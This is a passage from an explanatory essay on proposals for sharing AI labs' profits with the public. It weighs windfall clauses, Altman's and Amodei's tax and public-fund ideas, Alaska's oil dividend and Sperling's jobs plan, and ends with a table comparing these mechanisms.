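The promise appeals to investors because it is cheap today. If they see a 1% chance that the lab will make $2 trillion a year, that possibility adds only about $1.7 billion a year to the promise's expected cost. In return, the lab may win goodwill from governments and from staff who worry about inequality. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors could therefore justify signing such a clause to shareholders, much as they justify other corporate giving.

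A company that made $2 trillion a year would have a strong incentive to escape an agreement to share its profits. It could move profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed the agreement, or persuade a government to change the law. OpenAI's profit caps were a similar promise about very large future profits, and OpenAI removed them in 2025, before the public had received any money from them.

The clause also applies only to profits, and investors can become very rich before a lab makes any. Anthropic's founders were worth about $20 billion each after nine months in which the company made an operating loss. Rosa could lose her clients years before a windfall clause paid anything. If competition kept the labs' profits low, the clause might never pay at all. Most of the gains would then go to AI's users, including companies that had replaced their staff with it, and the clause would not cover those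 gains. No frontier lab has announced signing a windfall clause.

### Public wealth funds and taxes

A lab that pledged to give away a fifth of its profits would find it harder to raise money than rivals that made no such pledge. A tax on all of them would remove that disadvantage, except against labs in countries without the tax.

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a national fund, which would also collect a land tax and make payments to every adult. If Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $852 billion, the two companies would contribute shares worth about $59 billion a year, or around $170 for each American. To replace anyone's wages, the fund would need to tax the whole economy, as Altman intended.

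In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution, and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. A 3% levy on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $1 billion, or $3 per American. In October 2025, Anthropic published a longer list of economists' ideas, without endorsing all of them, including taxes on AI use and a national fund with stakes in AI companies. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it did not specify how much the labs would pay into it.

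These proposals would transfer money from investors if they became law. Until then they cost the labs nothing and may win goodwill that helps the labs resist other rules. Outsiders can judge how serious a lab is by whether it supports a bill that specifies a rate, and whether the politicians it helps elect vote for that bill.

Alaska shows that a public fund can work. The state has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between several hundred dollars and $2,000. But a law can't guarantee such payments permanently. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half. Oil is also easier to tax than AI, because companies can't move an oil field to another country.

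Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, thinks creating jobs should take priority over cash payments. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for staff. His plan would therefore help even people who never take one of the new jobs, whereas a cash dividend would do little to improve their bargaining position. But a dividend would let people choose whether to retrain, and a 58-year-old translator, for example, may not want to become a carer.

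| Method | Who decides how to use the money | Does it bind the lab or donor? | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board | It must spend on charitable purposes, but has no yearly minimum | Now, but slowly |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | Whoever runs the fund | Yes, once the fund owns the shares | After the fund sells shares |
| Founders' 80% pledge | The founders | Probably not | When they choose |
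| Windfall clause | Whoever the contract names | Yes, if a lab signs and a court can enforce it | Only after enormous profits |
| Tax or public wealth fund | Elected politicians | Yes, until they change the law | After a law passes |

Taxes and national funds are also limited because they mostly help the citizens of the country that collects them. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that sell their products around the world. Rosa and a translator in Manila can lose clients to the same chatbot, but the translator in Manila would get nothing from a US dividend. The Foundation and Anthropic's founders could choose to help her, though nobody could require them to.
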